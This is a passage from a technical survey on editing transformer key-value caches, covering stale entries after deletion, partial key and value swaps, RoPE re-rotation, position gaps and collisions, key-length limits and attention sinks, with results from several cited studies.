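With the old record masked, the models could still answer most questions about it, but recomputing the later entries removed much of that ability. On the two Qwen models, recomputation also clearly improved answers about the current facts, so the stale entries had been interfering with those answers. Every token kept its position in these tests. In a separate check, Zhou and colleagues removed the masked entries and shifted the later ones without recomputing their contents. This changed accuracy on the earlier facts by between −0.2 and +1.2 points, so the loss after recomputation came from the change in the entries' contents rather than from their positions.

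The later entries probably supplied the link between the facts. In 520 of the 600 cases, the old answer, such as "Dark Horse Comics", still appeared in the visible text. Nearly all of the net loss from rereading the text without the old record occurred in those cases.

In *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, Cai and Cai (2026) used prompts in which one event states "register S is online" and a later one says only that register M mirrors S. After prefill, they dropped the cache entries for the first event and asked for the state of M. They ran each case twice, changing only the value in the dropped event. On Qwen3-8B, the two runs gave different answers in 99 scorable cases, and in all 99 the answers followed the value in the dropped event.

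Later positions still held simple states like this, but mostly not conclusions drawn from the dropped information. When a question required a yes-or-no verdict based on that information, the model did no better than chance unless the text had told it to work out the verdict at the time. Adding that instruction raised the share of answers consistent with the dropped event from 6% to 51%.

This seems to conflict with Li's result, but the prompts differ. Li's rule gives the action for each value of the field, and the prompt ends by asking for an action, so the model can work out the answer while processing the prompt. Cai and Cai did not give the exact question until after the text. Later entries are therefore most likely to contain a conclusion when the prompt already makes clear what the model must decide.

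### The mismatch shrinks with distance

Stale entries can differ much more from the correct ones near an edit than far from it. *PatchKV* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaced a passage in the middle of a long text and compared the old entries for the unchanged text after it with fully recomputed ones. Across Qwen3-32B, GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, the cosine similarity between old and recomputed value vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was 0.68 to 0.75 just after the edit and 0.97 to 0.99 at the far end of the text. Keys were closer after being corrected for their new positions, at 0.90 to 0.94 near the edit and 0.994 to 0.997 far from it.

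When Yang and colleagues recomputed only the entries near the edit and reused the rest, the models reproduced the correct continuation in 81% to 87% of cases. The rate rose to between 95% and 97% when they also recomputed a small set of blocks that had received the most attention, most of them deep in the unchanged text where drift was small. Recomputing the same number of random blocks instead, or more blocks near the edit, gave no consistent gain.

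An entry far from the edit can be 98% similar to the correct one and still change the output, if the model relies on it heavily and the remaining 2% contains the old information. The statistical and functional claims from the previous section therefore need to be judged separately here. Li found that recomputing the roughly 15% of tokens whose keys and values had changed most gave the correct action only 13% of the time on the eight tasks, because the most changed entries were not the ones that held the conclusion.

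Old information can sometimes improve answers. When Yang and colleagues replaced a passage with a summary, their partly stale caches sometimes beat full recomputation, by 9 points on one set of questions with GLM-4-9B. The old entries apparently preserved evidence that the summary had left out. This can still mislead an experimenter, because the model was answering from text that was no longer in the prompt.

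### Why no effect doesn't mean no use

With Li's prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, changing the status field in the text reversed the decision, but overwriting the field's cache entries scored −0.028. A researcher who saw the same decision after the overwrite and concluded that it doesn't depend on the status would be wrong. The edit supports only the narrower conclusion that, with the later entries held at their old values, the model did not need the field's own entries to give this answer.

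The same problem can arise within one position when a model stores information in several features, because changing any one of them can have little effect. Li trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an internal state into many simpler features, and found one feature that separated the two conclusions perfectly. Setting that feature to its opposite value changed almost nothing, while setting 30 features together recovered 0.54 of the decision.

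Deletions mislead in the same way. Cai and Cai studied 247 runs in which Qwen3-8B had used search tools to answer a question. They dropped the tool output where the answer first appeared. The model still favored the correct answer in 242 runs, although the answer had plainly come from that output. Later entries were only a small part of the explanation. In 232 runs the answer also appeared elsewhere as text, often because the model had written it down. An experimenter who deletes a passage therefore has to look for copies in the visible text as well as in the cache.

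A change in the output also needs careful interpretation, because stale entries can cause errors that have nothing to do with the old information. *KVEraser* hid two numbers under the same label in a long text, then deleted the entries for the earlier one and moved the later entries up to fill the gap. Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly the remaining number in at most 3% of cases, compared with 100% after full recomputation. Such errors need not come from the deleted number. When Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, it often gave the remaining number together with others that matched neither of the two.

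On questions about long documents, by contrast, about half of the wrong answers after the same kind of deletion relied on the deleted passage. So a researcher who deletes the status line from the order prompt would need to record which wrong action the model takes. Canceling the order would suggest that "pending" is still stored in later entries, while an action that fits neither status would suggest that the cache is damaged.

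## What happens when only some layers, or only keys or values, are changed?

In the order example, Li overwrites the keys and values for the status in every layer. Many experiments change only a single layer, or only the values, to find out which part of an entry matters. These smaller edits leave old information at the edited position as well as at the later ones.

### One token, two layers

Suppose a researcher replaces only the value vector for "pending" at layer 5 with the value vector for "shipped" from a donor run. The donor run computed both the key and the value for "shipped" at layer 5 from the residual stream entering that layer. The stream then continued to layer 6 with layer 5's output added, so the donor's keys and values at layer 6 and above also differ from the recipient's. After the edit, the recipient has a "shipped" value at layer 5, but it still has the "pending" key at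 that layer and the "pending" keys and values at every other layer.

A later token attends to these entries one layer at a time. At layer 5 it picks up some information about "shipped", with a weight that depends on the old key. At layer 6 its query comes from a residual stream that already contains this information, but the entry at the status line still reflects "pending". The answer can therefore depend on both statuses. If the answer doesn't change, the model may not use the value at layer 5, or the higher layers may have supplied the old status again.

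*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally describes how the residual streams of all positions at one layer determine every key and value from that layer upward, as well as the next-token prediction. When the researchers copied the streams from a run on one task into a run on another, the second run's output distribution matched the first run's exactly, whichever layer they chose. An ordinary model therefore never sets the cache entries at layer 6 independently of those at layer 5.

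### The link between a key and its value

A key and a value at the same layer also depend on each other. CodeLlama-7B, for example, uses full multi-head attention, in which every query head has its own key-value head. For every token, each layer stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each. The layer computes all 8,192 from the same 4,096 numbers in the residual stream, so at most half of them can vary independently.

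Graef and Wasielewski (2025), in *Slim attention*, show that the key alone determines the value. Write x for the rescaled residual stream, so that k = W_K · x and v = W_V · x, leaving out the rotation for position, which one can undo. The matrix W_K is square, and a large square matrix almost always has an inverse. It follows that

x = W_K⁻¹ · k  and  v = W_V · W_K⁻¹ · k

Graef and Wasielewski use this formula to halve the size of the cache, since a model can store only the keys and compute the values from them. The formula also means that each edit to a key requires one particular change to the value to keep the two consistent. If W_V is also invertible, any edit to only the keys or only the values makes them inconsistent.

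Grouped-query attention removes this restriction. With eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, a layer computes 2,048 numbers from 4,096 inputs, 1,024 for the key and 1,024 for the value. *XQuant* (Tomar, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) saves memory by storing each layer's input and recomputing the keys and values from it. Under full multi-head attention, the input takes half as much space as the keys and values. Under grouped-query attention, the input is larger than the keys and values, so *XQuant* has to compress it first.

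If an experimenter changes a key but keeps the old value, an input that produces both must satisfy 2,048 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns, and in general many inputs do. However, the layer rescales its input to a fixed overall size, so no input can produce a sufficiently large key or value. Within that limit, a keys-only edit can be consistent with the unchanged value.

A toy model with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, shows when changing a key but not its value creates a pair that no input could produce. If the key is (x₁, x₂) and the value is (x₂, x₁), the input (3, 1) gives the key (3, 1) and the value (1, 3). Changing only the key to (5, 1) creates an impossible pair, because that key can only occur with the value (1, 5). If the key is just x₁ and the value is just x₂, changing the key from 3 to 5 and leaving the value at 1 gives a pair that the input (5, 1) produces.

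### Why the layers above still constrain the edit

The conflict also appears in the next layer of the toy model. Suppose that layer receives the same two numbers and computes the key x₁ + x₂. The original input (3, 1) gives a key of 4, which remains in the cache after the edit. But the edited pair requires the input (5, 1), which would give a key of 6.

The same happens in a full-size model. Matching the edited key and value at layer 5 imposes 2,048 conditions on the residual stream, and matching the old entry at layer 6 imposes another 2,048. That already equals the 4,096 numbers available, and each higher layer adds 2,048 more conditions. Because the layers aren't linear, this count doesn't prove that no stream could meet every condition, but one that did would be a remarkable coincidence. Qasim and colleagues report that Gemma 3 4B stores 69,632 numbers per token across its 34 layers,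 while its residual stream has only 2,560.

Neighboring layers also have similar inputs, because each layer adds only a modest amount to the residual stream. Tomar and colleagues relied on this in a version of their method that stores the first layer's input and then only the difference between each layer's input and the next. With three bits per number, this raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) by only 0.01. So if layer 5's input were substantially different, layer 6's usually would be too. Comparing the two layers' stored keys wouldn't reveal a mismatch between their inputs, though, because each layer applies its own matrices and the keys look different even in an unedited cache.

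### A change from 17 to 15

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, compared partial replacements with a complete one. They asked Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30, and it answered 17. When they raised the activation of a single neuron at the last position before the answer, the model answered 15 instead.

Both answers start with the digit 1, and Huang and Liu removed the edit before the model processed that digit. The text was therefore the same in both runs when the model chose the second digit, so the difference could only have come from the cache. The neuron is in the multilayer perceptron of layer 29, counting from 0, which runs after that layer's attention. This means the edit could change keys and values only in the last six layers, 30 to 35, and only at the edited position. Saved copies of the cache confirmed this.

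The log-odds of 7 against 5 as the second digit were +0.390 without the neuron edit and −0.030 with it, a shift of 0.420. The researchers then swapped cache entries between the two runs, in both directions, and recorded how much of the shift each swap reproduced.

| Entries swapped | Share of the shift |
|---|---|
| Keys and values, layers 30–35 | 100% |
| Keys and values, layers 32–33 | about 68% |
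| Values only, layers 32–33 | about 54% |
| Keys only, layers 32–33 | about 14% |

Swapping all six layers reproduced the other run's continuation exactly, as it had to, because the swapped entries were the only ones that differed. Like Li's full recomputation, this result confirms that the code works.

The shares for keys and values don't add up to 100% because they come from only two of the six affected layers. Swaps in layers 30–31 and 34–35 also moved the log-odds. But even if a researcher separated the keys from the values across all six layers, the two shares wouldn't have to add up. Suppose a later token gives the edited position weight a and receives the value v. If the new key changes the weight by Δa and the new value differs by Δv, the position's contribution changes by

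(a + Δa)(v + Δv) − a·v = Δa·v + a·Δv + Δa·Δv

Swapping only the key produces the first term, and swapping only the value produces the second. The last term appears only when both change. A new key also changes the weights of all the other tokens, since the weights sum to one, and the layers above don't respond in proportion to their input. In this case 54% and 14% add up to the 68% for the joint swap, so the interaction was small, but the result could differ for another prompt.

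The apparent effect of a layer also depends on whether one measures the answer or the log-odds. Moving the edited run's entries for layers 32–33 into the unedited run lowered the log-odds from +0.390 to +0.104, and the answer stayed at 17. The reverse swap raised them from −0.030 to +0.257, which changed the answer from 15 back to 17. The two shifts were almost the same size, but only the second changed the answer because the edited run started much closer to a tie. Someone who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that these layers control the choice in one direction and not in the other.

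Each partial swap creates a hybrid state, with some cache entries from one run and the rest from the other. The result shows how the continuation changes when only the swapped entries change. It doesn't show how much those entries contribute in an ordinary run, and Huang and Liu note that they did not test whether such hybrids ever occur naturally.

Another of their experiments shows how much an edit's effect depends on the layers above it. Using a hybrid in which only the values in layers 32–33 came from the unedited run, they compared replacing the output of one attention head in layer 33 with replacing the outputs of the other 31. The two changes were equally large and had nearly the same immediate effect on the log-odds, at 0.022 and 0.023. By the end of the network, the effects had grown to 0.153 and 0.034. When the researchers held the outputs of the last two multilayer perceptrons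 fixed, the gap between the effects shrank from 0.119 to 0.0025, so most of it came from how those two perceptrons responded to the changes.

All these percentages describe one selected case. Huang and Liu tested 18 prompts and followed up the only condition in which the neuron edit changed the model's preferred number. That prompt was unusually close to a tie. Its unedited log-odds between 17 and 15 were 0.39, while the median absolute value across the 18 prompts was about 19.8. On a new prompt, a slightly stronger neuron edit moved the log-odds of 7 against 5 from 10.93 to 10.57, and the answer remained 17. The split between keys and values may therefore not be typical of other prompts, let alone other models.

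### Whether later layers enlarge or correct an error

Engineers face the same problem when they give one model a cache that another model computed. They can translate the entries in some layers, but the translation introduces errors. In *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) used GPT-2 as both source and target and moved a window of six translated layers from the bottom of the network to the top. The loss was highest when the window was near either end and lowest in between.

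They attribute this U-shape to two opposing effects. An error that enters low in the network passes through many layers, each of which can enlarge it. Let s_ℓ be the difference that the translation causes in the residual stream after layer ℓ, and let L be the last layer. Then

‖s_L‖ ≤ (1 + δ)^(L−ℓ) · ‖s_ℓ‖

where δ limits how strongly the output that a layer adds can change when its input changes. If δ were 0.1, ten further layers could multiply the error by up to 2.6, and two could multiply it by up to 1.2. This is only an upper bound, and real layers can also shrink an error.

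An error that enters near the top has few layers left to correct it. To measure correction, Lee and colleagues split the final error into a part that still points in the original direction and a part at right angles to it:

‖s_L‖² = d² · ‖s_T‖² + β²

Here T is the highest translated layer, d is the fraction of the original error that remains in its original direction, and β is the size of the new error at right angles to it. If T is the last layer, no layer follows it, so d equals 1. As the researchers moved the window upward, the measured correction declined while β barely changed, which fits their explanation for the upper end of the U.

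This result doesn't directly apply to editing a finished cache. After translating the entries, Lee and colleagues ran the target model over the context again, using the translated entries inside the window and computing new ones above it. The higher layers could therefore react to the error at the positions where it occurred. In a finished cache, the higher entries at those positions don't change. A later token's residual stream still passes through the higher layers, which may correct it, but the token also attends to the old entries there. If the model returns to its original answer after a low-layer edit, the reason may be those old entries rather than the network's ability to repair errors.

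Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Cache Distillation*, studied errors spread over every layer. They used caches from MistralLite to run Mistral-7B, which has the same architecture but different weights. Copying the cache unchanged gave a perplexity above 100, compared with 4.15 when Mistral-7B processed the text itself. Their simplest working version rebuilt the keys and values in each layer from compressed codes, using separate formulas for the two, and gave a perplexity of 6.79.

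They assume that the error at each layer follows a recurrence:

e_(ℓ+1) ≤ α_ℓ · e_ℓ + γ_ℓ · r_ℓ

The error entering the next layer is at most a multiple α_ℓ of the current error plus a multiple of r_ℓ, the error in the rebuilt keys and values at this layer. If the multipliers α_ℓ exceed one, early errors can grow with depth. To interrupt this growth, the researchers "patched" a few layers. At each one, they used a small network to predict the normalized input that Mistral-7B would have had, then computed both the key and the value from that prediction. Without patching, the measured error rose with depth, while with patching it dropped back at every patched layer.

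Perplexity fell to 5.97 with one patched layer, 5.33 with three, 5.02 with five and 4.82 with eight, so a few layers accounted for much of the damage. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from restoring the link between keys and values, because the patched layers also used a more powerful prediction method. The reset also applies only to the stored state of the prompt. A new token that attended to faulty entries in lower layers still carries that error in its residual stream when it reaches a patched layer.

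### Editing after prefill and steering during it

A steered prefill carries the change into the higher layers and the later prompt tokens, whereas an edit to a finished cache does not. The table shows this difference for the order example, where the steering vector is a "shipped" direction added to the residual stream at "pending".

| Change at the status token | Key and value at layer 5 | Its entries above layer 5 | Entries of later prompt tokens |
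|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the value at layer 5 | From different runs | Old | Old |
| Overwrite the key and value at layer 5 | From the same run | Old | Old |
| Overwrite the entries in all layers | From the same run | New | Old |
| Add a vector before layer 5 during prefill | From the same altered stream | Recomputed | Recomputed |

Which keys and values change depends on where the vector enters. Huang and Liu's neuron edit came after the attention step in layer 29, so that layer's own keys and values didn't change. Their experiment used both methods, with the neuron edit during prefill and the cache swaps afterwards. In the run with the neuron edit, the model computed the entries in layers 30 to 35 from one altered stream, so they were consistent with each other. The partial swaps mixed these entries with others computed from the unaltered stream.

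Steering during prefill still creates a mismatch at the layer where the vector is added, because the residual stream above that layer is no longer what the layers below would produce. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added the vector at several layers, which creates a mismatch at each one.

Overwriting the value at layer 5 also tests only how that vector affects later tokens while the rest of the cache stays fixed, whereas steering at layer 5 tests the total effect of the altered stream, including everything the model then computes from it. If steering toward "shipped" stops the model from canceling the order, the information may have reached the answer through the status token's own entries, those of the line break after it, or both.

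## What happens when a cached key carries the wrong position?

A cached key depends on both its token and the token's position in the text. If the shop in the order example processes its cancellation policy once and inserts the cached entries into a later conversation, the keys still carry their old positions. Anyone who moves, deletes, adds or averages keys has to correct for this.

### How RoPE encodes distance

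RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. *TriAttention* (2026) gives the usual rule. A vector with d numbers has d/2 pairs, numbered f = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At position p, the model turns pair f by the angle ω_f · p, where

ω_f = 10,000^(−2f/d)

With d = 128, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and completes a circle about every six tokens. A pair in the middle turns by 0.01 radians per token and takes 628 tokens to complete a circle. The slowest pair turns by about 0.0001 radians per token and takes more than 50,000 tokens.

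Consider one pair with frequency ω. Before rotation, the query's arrow has length |q| and angle α, and the key's arrow has length |k| and angle β. If the query is at position m and the key at position n, rotation changes the angles to α + ωm and β + ωn and leaves the lengths alone. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them:

q′ · k′ = |q| |k| cos(ω(m − n) + α − β)

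The positions enter only through the distance m − n. The attention logit is the sum of these terms over all pairs, divided by √d, so it too depends on position only through this distance. Adding 1,000 to every position in a text would not change any logit.

*Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) explains that implementations usually cache keys after rotating them, because a token's position doesn't change during ordinary generation. They usually leave values unrotated, since position mainly affects how much weight a token gets rather than what it contributes.

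### A key read from 1,000 tokens too far away

Unnikrishnan gives the example of a key cached at position 50 and reused at position 1,050. For a query at position 1,100, the distance should be 50, but the key still has the rotation for position 50, so the model computes the logit for a distance of 1,050. Each pair's angle is wrong by 1,000 times the pair's frequency. If the query's and key's arrows would have pointed the same way at the right distance, the pair's contribution is multiplied by the cosine of that error.

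| Frequency (radians per token) | Error after 1,000 tokens | Share of the contribution that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 radians | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 10 radians | −0.84 |
| 0.001 | 1 radian | 0.54 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 radian | 0.995 |

The pair with frequency 0.01 now lowers the logit instead of raising it. The fastest pair's contribution is practically arbitrary, since an error of 1,000 tokens leaves 0.56 but an error of 1,002 would leave −0.99. The slowest pair's contribution barely changes, and it would keep its sign until the error reached about 15,700 tokens.

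A misplaced key can therefore still match a query on content through its slow pairs, but it disrupts heads that depend on exact distance. Many heads favor particular distances. *TriAttention* used each head's average query and key to predict its logits from distance alone. In each of three models, the average correlation between the predicted and actual logits was above 0.5.

Even an error of one token affects the fast pairs. If a researcher overwrites "pending" with a status that is one token longer, every later key should move by one position. If the keys keep their old positions, an aligned pair at frequency 1 keeps only 0.54 of its contribution, while one at 0.01 keeps almost all of it.

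### Turning a key to its new position

Because turning an arrow twice adds the two angles, the correction is simple. Let R_p be the rotation for position p and k the key before rotation. The cache holds R_p · k. To move it to position p′, one turns it by the difference:

R_(p′−p) · (R_p · k) = R_p′ · k

This correction, called re-rotation, turns each pair of numbers in the example's key by 1,000 times the pair's frequency. *PACE* (Chatterjee, 2026) proves that the result is exactly the key the model would have cached at the new position from the same k. In tests reported in *KV Packet* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), correcting the positions of stored passages took about one hundred-thousandth of the arithmetic needed to recompute them. The code must use the same frequencies and pairing as the model, since some implementations pair neighboring numbers and others pair number i with number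 i + d/2.

Li inserted the separately processed user profile shortly before the question, with and without re-rotating its keys. The model's decision agreed with full recomputation 78% of the time with re-rotation and 18% without it. The uncorrected keys had been computed from position 0, so they probably placed the profile too far from the question and at positions already used by the text at the start of the conversation.

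Another solution is to store keys before rotation, then rotate each one to match its position in the new prompt after loading it, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) do in *Adaptive KV Cache Reuse for Fast Long-Context LLM Serving*. Unrotated keys are also easier to compress. *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches* (2026) found that compressing keys after rotation gave 41% to 64% more error than compressing them before.

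Position also affects comparisons between caches. *KVCOMM* (2025) points out that when a token appears at different positions in two prompts, rotation can change its key by orders of magnitude more than the surrounding text does. A researcher measuring how much an edit changed the contents of later keys should undo the rotation before comparing the caches.

Rounding errors limit how often one can re-rotate the same stored key. Chatterjee's system renumbers its cache repeatedly during long coding sessions, and 16-bit storage adds a rounding error each time a key moves. When Chatterjee imitated the rounding of a million-token session, accuracy fell from 100% to 84%. Chatterjee fixed this by saving a copy of each key at its first move and computing every later position from that copy in 32-bit arithmetic. In a simulation with 60 moves, this reduced the largest relative error from 0.031 to 0.003.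 A single transplant needs only one re-rotation, but an experiment that tests a passage at many positions should re-rotate the original keys each time.

### Why adding and averaging keys fails

Arithmetic on keys from different positions can go wrong even when every key is genuine. Suppose a token has the same unrotated key at positions 100 and 300. In the coordinate pair that rotates by 0.01 radians per token, the two cached arrows are 2 radians apart. If each has length 1, their average has length cos(1), or about 0.54. If the positions were 314 tokens apart, the arrows would cancel almost completely.

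Rotation doesn't change an arrow's length, so the key would have length 1 in that pair at any single position. Averaging the key over many positions shrinks the pairs that rotate quickly almost to nothing, while the pairs that rotate slowly keep most of their length.

Averaging before rotation avoids this. *TriAttention* measured how tightly a head's queries and keys cluster by dividing the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors, which gives 1 if they all point the same way. Before rotation, the ratio on Qwen3-8B was about 0.98 for text about mathematics, code and general conversation. After rotation, the same vectors spread out along arcs.

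Merging keys can distort attention even when their positions are correct. If two tokens have identical keys and each adds e^s to the denominator of the softmax, replacing them with one average key reduces their total contribution from 2e^s to e^s. *KeepKV* (2025) proves more generally that a merged entry gets less attention than the originals did together.

Subtracting cached keys from different positions causes a related problem. In the example with an angle of 2 radians, the difference between the two keys is an arrow of length 1.68, although they have the same content. If the donors share a position, the subtraction is sound, but the result still carries that position's rotation, so adding it to a key at a different position adds the intended change at the wrong angle. The safe procedure is to undo every rotation, do the arithmetic, and rotate the result to the target position.

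Pustovit tried to make a model write more careful code by adding the difference between caches built from careful and sloppy examples. Changing both keys and values reduced the share of outputs with valid syntax to 27% at strength 1.0. When the edit changed only the values, all the outputs from Qwen3-8B stayed valid up to strength 2.0, and a score for defensive coding rose from 0.60 to 1.93 out of 9. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated value edits up to strength 3.0.

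Pustovit attributes the failure to adding rotated keys from different positions. That is plausible, but keys also affect the output through the softmax, so a large change to them could cause damage even if their rotation were correct. Repeating the edit with unrotated keys would distinguish between the two explanations.

Cache steering seems to contradict this result, since Belitsky and colleagues add vectors to keys as well as values, without correcting for rotation, and often improve accuracy. They take the vectors from the last token of the training prompts, such as the line break after "assistant", and add them to the token with the same role in the new prompt. They note that the two tokens are at different positions. The final tokens usually differ in position within each pair of training prompts too, because only one of the prompts contains worked reasoning.

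Cache steering probably works despite this because the key edit is weak and covers only one token. On Llama-3.2-1B, the best results came with a multiplier of about 0.3 for keys and 6 for values, and accuracy changed little as the key multiplier went from 0 (no key edit) to 0.4. Averaging over many pairs of prompts would also shrink the fast-rotating pairs of key dimensions, where the angles vary most. The success of cache steering is therefore weak evidence that adding keys across positions is safe.

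### Gaps after a deletion

If a researcher deletes a passage from the cache and leaves the other keys unchanged, the remaining positions have a gap. Text before the gap still seems as far from the question as it did originally, although fewer entries now lie between them.

Chatterjee tested long gaps with coding sessions of 100,000 tokens on Qwen3-8B. Early steps defined class names, fees and rounding rules, and later steps required code that used them. The cache kept only 2,048 tokens, but a plan of the coming steps ensured that it held over 99% of the tokens the model needed. When cached keys kept their original positions, the code passed 93% of checks with the definitions 2,000 tokens back and 64% with them 90,000 back. The answers still contained 98% to 100% of the defined names and values, so the model mostly found the facts but applied them less reliably.

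When Chatterjee renumbered the kept tokens so that none was more than 8,192 positions from the query, the code passed 97% to 100% of checks at every distance. But distance alone doesn't explain the differences in pass rate. With a limit of about 40,000, the definitions were roughly 24,000 positions from the query in three of the settings, yet the pass rates were 56%, 64% and 93%.

Closing a gap in positions also requires changing the query's position. In *Compression Does Not End at Selection*, Hong and Zhang (2026) gave Qwen2-7B-Instruct 500 questions about long chat histories. They kept the same selected entries each time and changed only the positions.

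| Keys from the history | Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original positions | Original position | 26.4% |
| Consecutive positions | Original position | 8.4% |
| Consecutive positions | Directly after the history | 36.2% |

Moving only the keys replaced many gaps with one large gap between the history and the question. An experimenter can make this mistake by shortening the cache without resetting the position counter for new tokens.

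In wider tests, closing the gaps gave better answers in 32 of 36 comparisons. *SelKV* (2026) reports that about 15% of outputs from short-context models fell into repetition when the gaps were left open. But on long-context models with more than 75% of the entries removed, closing the gaps could harm retrieval.

Researchers who delete cache entries therefore have to specify what happens to positions. Masking the entries keeps the original distances. Removing them and closing the gap imitates a shorter text, but also brings all the tokens before the gap closer to the question. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, closing the gaps changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, so the choice may matter little when the deleted passage is short. When it is long, researchers can delete irrelevant text of the same length and close that gap to see how much of the effect comes from distance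 alone.

### Two entries at the same position

The opposite error occurs when someone joins two caches that both start at position 0. The attention formula doesn't require positions to be distinct, so the code runs normally. Corresponding tokens in the two passages are then the same distance from the question, and their keys no longer encode which passage came first.

Pustovit tested joined caches on 200 questions that required linking facts from two paragraphs. Qwen3-8B answered 78.0% correctly with the joined caches and 84.0% when it processed both paragraphs in one pass. Computing the second cache with the first as its prefix gave 84.5%. But this both corrects the positions and lets the second paragraph attend to the first, so the loss of about six points can't be attributed to position alone. Re-rotating the second cache's keys to their correct positions before joining the caches would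 isolate the effect of the position collision.

Collisions and gaps can also arise by accident. *Position Encoding in Transformers* calls position offsets the most error-prone part of an implementation, because prefill, generation, padding and cached prefixes must all use the same number for the same token. A useful test is to remove an entry and put it back unchanged, then check that the output matches the unedited run.

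### Models that store position differently

Some models rotate only part of each key. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) reports that only the first 25% of pairs rotate in Gemma 4's full-attention layers. A correction that also rotated the other pairs would introduce an error.

Vision-language models such as Qwen2.5-VL use multimodal RoPE, which gives each image token a time, height and width position and encodes each of the three in different pairs of key dimensions. Moving an image to a later point in a conversation changes its time position but not the layout of its parts, so only the time pairs need re-rotation. Li moved cached images by 161 positions this way, and the answers agreed with those from full recomputation 99% of the time. The code must select the right pairs for each model, because Qwen2.5-VL keeps each axis's pairs together while Qwen3-VL interleaves them.

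DeepSeek's models store each token's rotation in a small additional key rather than in the compressed vector, so one can copy the compressed vector unchanged and re-rotate only the small key. Li found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's decisions after this correction always matched those from full recomputation.

### What re-rotation leaves unchanged

Re-rotation corrects a key's angle but keeps the content that the model computed in the old context, and it leaves the value unchanged. Chatterjee's proof takes the unrotated key k as given. Above the first layer, k depends on the earlier tokens and their distances, so a token actually processed at the new position after different text would usually have a different k.

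The correction reproduces the ordinary cache when everything the token attended to shifts by the same amount as the token, because the distances between them don't change. Closing a gap doesn't meet this condition. If a researcher deletes the status line from the order prompt and re-rotates the later keys, those keys have the right positions but are still stale.

A passage computed on its own likewise lacks information from the text that now comes before it. Chen and colleagues therefore use passages with corrected positions and no other repair as the lower bound in their comparisons.

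## How do changes in size and direction disturb attention?

Re-rotation turns a key by a known angle without changing its length. Most other edits, such as zeroing an entry, adding a vector to it or replacing it with another entry, change both length and direction. The effect depends on whether the edit changes keys or values.

### Values add up, but keys compete

As noted earlier, changing a token's value by Δv changes the attention output by a·Δv, where a is the token's weight, while changing its key also changes the weights of the other tokens. If a key edit raises the token's logit by δ, the token's weight becomes

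a′ = a·e^δ / (1 − a + a·e^δ)

and the softmax divides every other weight by the same denominator.

Suppose a query gives three tokens the logits 2, −1 and −3. The table shows what several edits do to their weights.

| Edit | Logits | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, −1, −3 | 0.946, 0.047, 0.006 |
| Mask the third token | 2, −1, −∞ | 0.953, 0.047, 0 |
| Set the third key to zero | 2, −1, 0 | 0.844, 0.042, 0.114 |
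| Set the first key to zero | 0, −1, −3 | 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 |
| Double the first key's length | 4, −1, −3 | 0.992, 0.007, 0.001 |

Zeroing a key sets its logit to 0 but doesn't delete the token. Zeroing the third key raises its weight about 18-fold, because 0 is much higher than its original logit of −3. Zeroing the first key leaves that token with most of the attention, because 0 is still higher than the other two logits. If a researcher zeroes both the key and the value of the third token, the token receives 11% of the attention and contributes nothing, which shrinks the contributions of the other two by about 11%.

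Doubling a key's length doubles its logit. This gives the first token more weight, but it would give the third less, because its logit would fall from −3 to −6. A key can have a positive logit for one query and a negative one for another, so lengthening it makes the token's weight vary more from query to query.

Masking does remove a token, and its effect on the output o has a simple form:

o′ − o = a/(1 − a) · (o − v)

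The change is small if the token had little weight or if its value v was close to the output. Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2026) point out in *The KV-Surgeon* that a token can therefore receive a lot of attention and still be nearly redundant.

### How long a natural key can be

The rescaling of each layer's input, mentioned earlier, sets an exact limit on the length of its keys. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the usual formula:

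RMSNorm(h) = √D · h / ‖h‖

Here D is the number of entries in the residual stream. Whatever h is, the rescaled vector has length √D. The layer then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and applies the key matrix. If M is the key matrix with the gains folded in, it can stretch a vector by at most its largest singular value, σ_max(M), so

‖k‖ ≤ √D · σ_max(M)

For example, if D is 4,096 and the largest singular value is 2, no natural key in that head is longer than 128. RoPE doesn't affect the limit. If the layer adds a bias vector to its keys, the limit rises by the length of that vector. The same formula with the value matrix gives the maximum length of the values.

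A researcher can compute the limit on key length from the model's weights and reject any edited key that exceeds it. A key below the limit may still be unnatural, because only an input pointing in one particular direction reaches the limit and ordinary keys are usually much shorter.

Some models also normalize the keys themselves, which imposes a stricter limit. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, write the operation as

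k̂_j = γ_j · k_j / S(k)

where S(k) is the root mean square of the key's d entries and γ_j is a learned gain. Leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the key has length √d before the gains apply. Its final length must then lie between √d times the smallest gain and √d times the largest, ignoring signs. If d is 128 and every gain is 1, all keys have length 11.3. Zeroing a key, doubling it or averaging two different keys then always gives a key that no input could produce, even without the length lost by averaging rotated keys. To check an edited key, one can undo its rotation, divide out the gains and see whether the length is √d.

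Qwen3 and Gemma 3 normalize their keys this way, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 don't. Other methods of controlling logits don't have this effect on the cache. One is QK-Clip, which Han and colleagues compare with key normalization. It shrinks the query and key weights during training whenever a logit exceeds a threshold. A model trained with QK-Clip alone has only the looser limit.

### Attention sinks

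Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Sun and colleagues traced how sinks form in Llama and Qwen models. When they placed each vocabulary token at the start of a text, over 98% of the tokens developed extreme values in a few entries of the residual stream. Early layers add these values, and late layers cancel them.

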